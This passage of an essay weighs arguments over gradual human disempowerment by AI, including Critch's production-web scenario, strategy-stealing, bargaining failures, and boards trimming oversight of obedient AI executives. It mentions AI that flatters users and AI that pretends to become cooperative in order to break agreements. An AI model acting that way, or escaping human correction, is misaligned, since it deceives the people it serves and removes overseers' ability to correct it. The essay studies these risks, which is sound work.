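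Davidson expects ordinary people to lose their wages, but humans would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. A government could tax AI, give everyone a lump sum, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. He also thinks people with money would keep their influence over culture because they would decide what to pay for, even if AI produced most of what they read and watched.

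The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended a similar view in an online exchange with several people who had worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. He argued that if engineers achieve "single-single" alignment (of one AI with one principal) at little extra cost, the problem won't be existential. Before changing how a company or government worked, its leaders would ask AI what would happen, and if it predicted that every human would lose power, they would do something else. They wouldn't have to be public-spirited, since even a thoroughly selfish leader wants to keep power. (Greenblatt did worry that a few people would use AI to seize it.)

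He relied partly on Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that people with equally good AI can copy any strategy a hostile AI might use to gain influence, and so keep their share. Suppose people have 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI has 1%. If the AI devotes everything to gaining long-term influence and people devote only a tenth of what they have, the AI ends up with about 9% of that influence, which is a serious loss, but people keep the rest. On this view, people who ignore good advice lose some influence to those who take it, but humans as a whole stay in charge.

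### Advice that changes nothing

Foreseeing the harm didn't protect the peasants who cleared their hillside or the ten firms that dropped human review. Davidson expects a small group of leaders to do better, but he also raised an objection to his own view. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of officials and executives whose agreement would matter, which would make deals much harder to reach.

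Leaders may also not want the advice. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't create wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes also considered the American officials who restricted COVID testing early in the pandemic. They probably never asked whether restricting tests was a good idea. Junior officials would have asked an obedient assistant what the standard procedure was, senior ones would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them, and it would have answered both questions correctly.

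Greenblatt would reply that not everybody has to listen to their AI. That works for investments, where a sensible person can prosper while others make mistakes, but not for a treaty that needs nearly everyone. Byrnes pointed out that if half the decision-makers let their AI negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Those who listen may then be worse off than those who don't, as with the ten firms.

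Davidson also raised the possibility that companies may not sell truthful AI even when they know how to build it. Customers may prefer an assistant that flatters them and their political side, and governments may prefer one that justifies their plans. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted it. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use.

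An assistant that flatters the person it serves because they enjoy it isn't clearly disobedient. The case for AI advisers therefore depends on their being wise as well as obedient, and the two can conflict. Byrnes imagined an AI that gives more weight to what people would endorse on reflection than to their wish not to have their beliefs questioned. It might improve its users' decisions, but its developers would have chosen which of the users' preferences counted, and the people who most needed it might refuse to use it.

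### Splitting the gains

Even principals who take good advice have to agree on who gets what. One contributor to the disempowerment paper replied to Davidson that cooperation usually creates a bargaining problem with no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Suppose two companies would save 10 between them by slowing down. Each has an obedient negotiator that tries to get as much as possible and publicly commits to accepting no less than 7. They can't both get 7, so there is no deal, although sharing the savings would have left both companies better off.

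More capable negotiators might avoid this mistake, or they might make such commitments sooner and more firmly. In another discussion, a contributor imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with its own highly capable AI diplomat, and wasn't sure whether the diplomats would end it. He said the empirical crux was whether collective action problems become easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". Some evidence suggests that a lack of intelligence isn't always the problem. The agents in the fishery experiment wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted down the ones that expelled members.

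Obedient AI could also make people better at fighting over a fixed sum. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud described a future in which most people live on payments from the state and can get ahead only by campaigning for bigger payments to their own group. He expects many citizens to feel forced to become full-time activists. If every group has an excellent AI lobbyist, the lobbyists' efforts may largely cancel out, but any group that gave up its lobbyist would lose out to the others.

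The parties also have to trust each other's AI. Davidson describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which one country's AI can't verify that another's will keep a promise without inspecting all its training data and code. The second country refuses because it fears that the inspecting AI, which nobody has verified either, will pass on its secrets.

This complicates an argument by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, who suggested that people could ask their first obedient AI systems to design more cooperative ones. She added that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought others might do the same. But the benefit depends on whether others can tell that the change is real, because an AI that only pretended to change could collect the gains and then break the agreement.

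### AI that serves the institution

Davidson says the few dozen people at the top of the leading states and companies control those institutions. Kulveit thinks such people mostly serve their institutions, as modern kings do, and expects an institution's AI to do the same. An official might ask such an AI whether people are losing control of the government, and it might honestly answer yes. But if the official then asked how to weaken the government, the AI would refuse because that would be illegal, and it might offer mental health advice instead.

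Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit had already answered the first question with a dilemma. If the American government's AI serves the state in general, humans may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist.

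But this dilemma leaves out divided authority, the ordinary arrangement in constitutional states. An AI system might follow the president on some matters and the legislature or courts on others. Nobody would then have complete control, but people could still change what the system did. It is harder to say whether they would keep doing so once overruling the AI usually led to worse results.

A personal AI representative can advise most citizens and argue for them, but it can't give them anything to bargain with. One critic asked what it could do for a low-paid worker who had been replaced by robots and owned almost nothing. A government might also run tens of thousands of copies of a far better model than the one advising the worker. Greenblatt's proposal is to help people use the power they already have, so it would help shareholders much more than this worker.

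### Trading later control for present advantage

The contributor who raised the bargaining problem also thought leaders might lose power even with perfect information. Leaders might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI would take over. If enough leaders accepted, the rest would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson objected that this scenario involves misaligned AI, because otherwise each leader could hand over to an AI that kept representing them.

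Davidson seems right about that version. An obedient AI has no ambitions of its own, so it wouldn't ask for anything in a hundred years. But a leader might still reduce human oversight to gain speed, without giving the AI anything in return.

Another participant in the exchange with Greenblatt illustrated the point with two imagined groups of people and AI. After a week, only the more powerful group survives. The people in the first group tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while those in the second add that they must stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first group would survive, but its people would no longer be in power.

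Greenblatt replied that if the second group's AI was properly aligned, it could pursue power in exactly the same ways. It would only have to let people decide how to use the resources in the long run, and spend a little on keeping them alive. He estimated that feeding everyone now costs around 1% of world output. He thought they disagreed mainly about whether people would have to give something up once to stay in charge or keep giving things up.

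That difference matters a lot. Suppose two groups start out equally rich and their wealth grows by 10% a year. If one of them gives up 1% of its wealth once, it stays 99% as rich as the other. If it gives up one percentage point of growth every year, it will be about 40% as rich after a century and 1% as rich after five centuries.

Greenblatt also considered what would happen if engineers hadn't solved alignment. Suppose the careful group is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and that the winner takes everything. If the careful group stops for a month to work on alignment, it will still finish first a third of the time. If that work succeeds half the time, its people keep control in one case out of six, compared with nearly one in two when alignment is already solved. Greenblatt blamed this on the failure to align the AI, not on gradual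 disempowerment. But the calculation also shows how much a short delay can reduce a group's chance of keeping control when nobody else has agreed to wait.

### When everyone becomes more capable

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power until it controls the future, even if it is aligned with its user and developer. One reader replied that a fully corrigible AI would solve this problem. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it, but the reader meant something stronger, an AI so closely tied to its user that it is part of them. The reader compared using such an AI to having prosthetic legs, and using an independent agent to being carried by other people in a sedan chair. The reader admitted that research on this kind of corrigibility was still at the conceptual stage.

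If engineers could build such an AI, it would help with one of Kulveit's worries. Its users would still be doing the thinking, in an extended sense, so they wouldn't be left approving recommendations they didn't understand. But making each person more capable doesn't solve a coordination problem, and may make it worse. Greenblatt agreed with the reader about corrigible AI, but a contributor to the disempowerment paper replied that even perfectly aligned personal representatives might not solve important collective problems in people's favour.

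He compared humanity to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other humans work for companies and governments that want the land. These humans grow richer because they don't have to consult any monkeys, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell the forest and then go broke paying rent. He invited people to find flaws in the comparison. An important one is that the humans in the city act for themselves, while in a world of obedient AI every company's AI would still act for somebody. The story is therefore better as a warning that citizens could lose out to powerful institutions than as a prediction that all humans would lose out.

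Before publishing his best-known scenario in March 2021, Critch wrote that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. He preferred to build AI that fits into society from the start, by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than its user. Someone had suggested to him that AI could instead help each user understand and influence society, another single-single problem. That could work where people mainly lack understanding, but where they disagree about what to do, it would just help each of them press their own case more effectively.

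### The production web

Critch's scenario appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It goes like this:

1. Several companies sell software that recommends profitable business decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, even resolving conflicts among staff.
2. Companies that don't use the software heavily fall behind, so almost every industry adopts it.
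3. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Machines replace the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. The web sells people plenty of cheap goods. Its companies pay one another in digital currencies, too quickly for regulators to follow. Low prices make it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed, and company boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
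5. People finally realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them too much to shut them down.
6. The companies gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments loosen their rules to attract business. Critch argues that competition leads to the same outcome regardless of who takes each step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. A friend who gets distracted soon catches up, so persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. He therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as aligning each AI.

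Christiano thought the story described misaligned AI. He asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its AI served the shareholders. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive could make just as much money from the same trades and still use it as the shareholders wanted. If things were going badly, it could discuss with the board how to avoid a disaster. If oxygen was running out, it should work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories.

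These objections succeed against the story as Critch first told it, in which the companies' AI has objectives that nobody chose. That contradicts line 2, which says each AI is obedient. Critch agreed to call the companies misaligned, though he would have said "imperfectly aligned". He then explained how he imagined the change. At first, the AI chief executive checks with the board at regular meetings. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because of competition law.

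This version is a much better challenge to the inference. The AI obeys each instruction and gives an honest warning, and the boards are in the same position as the ten firms that dropped their reviewers. Critch also argued that alignment is a matter of degree, and that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This calculation applies to a company only if its AI's small errors all push in the same direction and nobody corrects them. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the board wants, 10,000 decisions preserve only 37%. If the board corrects the AI after every 100 decisions, it always keeps at least 99%, but competition discourages the board from making those corrections.

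The ending remains the weakest part, because even rushed board members would want breathable air, and an obedient AI could hardly overlook that. Christiano expected competition to do harm mainly through insecure property rights, a race for resources in space, or war between blocs that save at different rates. He thought people could preserve human values while giving up very little, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run but expected companies that aim only for growth to gain a decisive lead early on. By the end, they disagreed more about how hard it would be to strike a bargain than about whether obedience was enough.

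### How much depends on the word "aligned"

Some of these arguments are hard to compare because the participants mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit considers an AI roughly aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Under that definition, he denies that the convincing versions of his thesis require misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. At the other extreme, an aligned AI would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit accepts that his thesis would require AI that is misaligned in that sense.

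The second meaning puts the conclusion into the premise, so it can't show that obedience is enough. Even this meaning guarantees control only if people would want control on reflection. They might prefer to leave some decisions to a wiser AI, and Davidson himself thinks refusing could be a grave mistake.

Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about how people and institutions behave, not only about what words mean. After Kulveit explained the narrower meaning, Davidson accepted it for the sake of argument and was still much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

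### Definitions, facts and forecasts

Two other disagreements, like the one over the meaning of "aligned", are about definitions. One is whether humanity has lost control if only a few people keep it, a situation Davidson and Greenblatt call concentration of power. The other is whether people lose control when they hand decisions to an AI that decides well. Participants could settle both by saying what they mean by losing control, though they might still disagree about which outcome would be worse.

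The factual disagreements are more useful to investigate, because people could begin collecting evidence with the systems they have now.

| Factual question | Observation that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Do leaders act on accurate advice that they dislike? | Record AI advisers' forecasts before decisions, and count how often leaders change course when the advice goes against their immediate interests |
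| Do better negotiators make agreement easier? | Give people with conflicting aims better and better AI negotiators in the same dispute, and see whether they reach and keep more agreements |
| Does an institution's AI serve its leaders or the institution? | See which it follows when an office-holder's orders conflict with the institution's rules, and who can change its instructions |
| Does human oversight keep costing companies growth? | Compare similar companies with and without regular human checks over several generations of AI |
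| Can rivals verify each other's AI without exposing secrets? | Hide known defects in test systems and see whether outside inspectors with limited access find them |
| Will customers choose truth over flattery? | Offer users both kinds of assistant and track which they keep using and paying for |

None of these observations would settle the question. A leader may take advice about interest rates but ignore advice about an arms race, and companies may behave differently when their survival is at stake. But if better negotiators reached fewer agreements even in minor disputes, Davidson would have less reason to expect a deal between great powers.

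The remaining disagreements are over forecasts of how many companies and states will lead in AI, how fiercely they will compete, and whether humans will still own the wealth that AI produces. Davidson also predicts that gradual disempowerment would be slow and visible enough for people to respond as problems appear, and he concludes that most work on it can wait. But by the time people notice the problem, they may already have less power to fix it. A sensible test is whether, at each stage, the people who want to restore human oversight still have enough votes, money or legal authority to do so.
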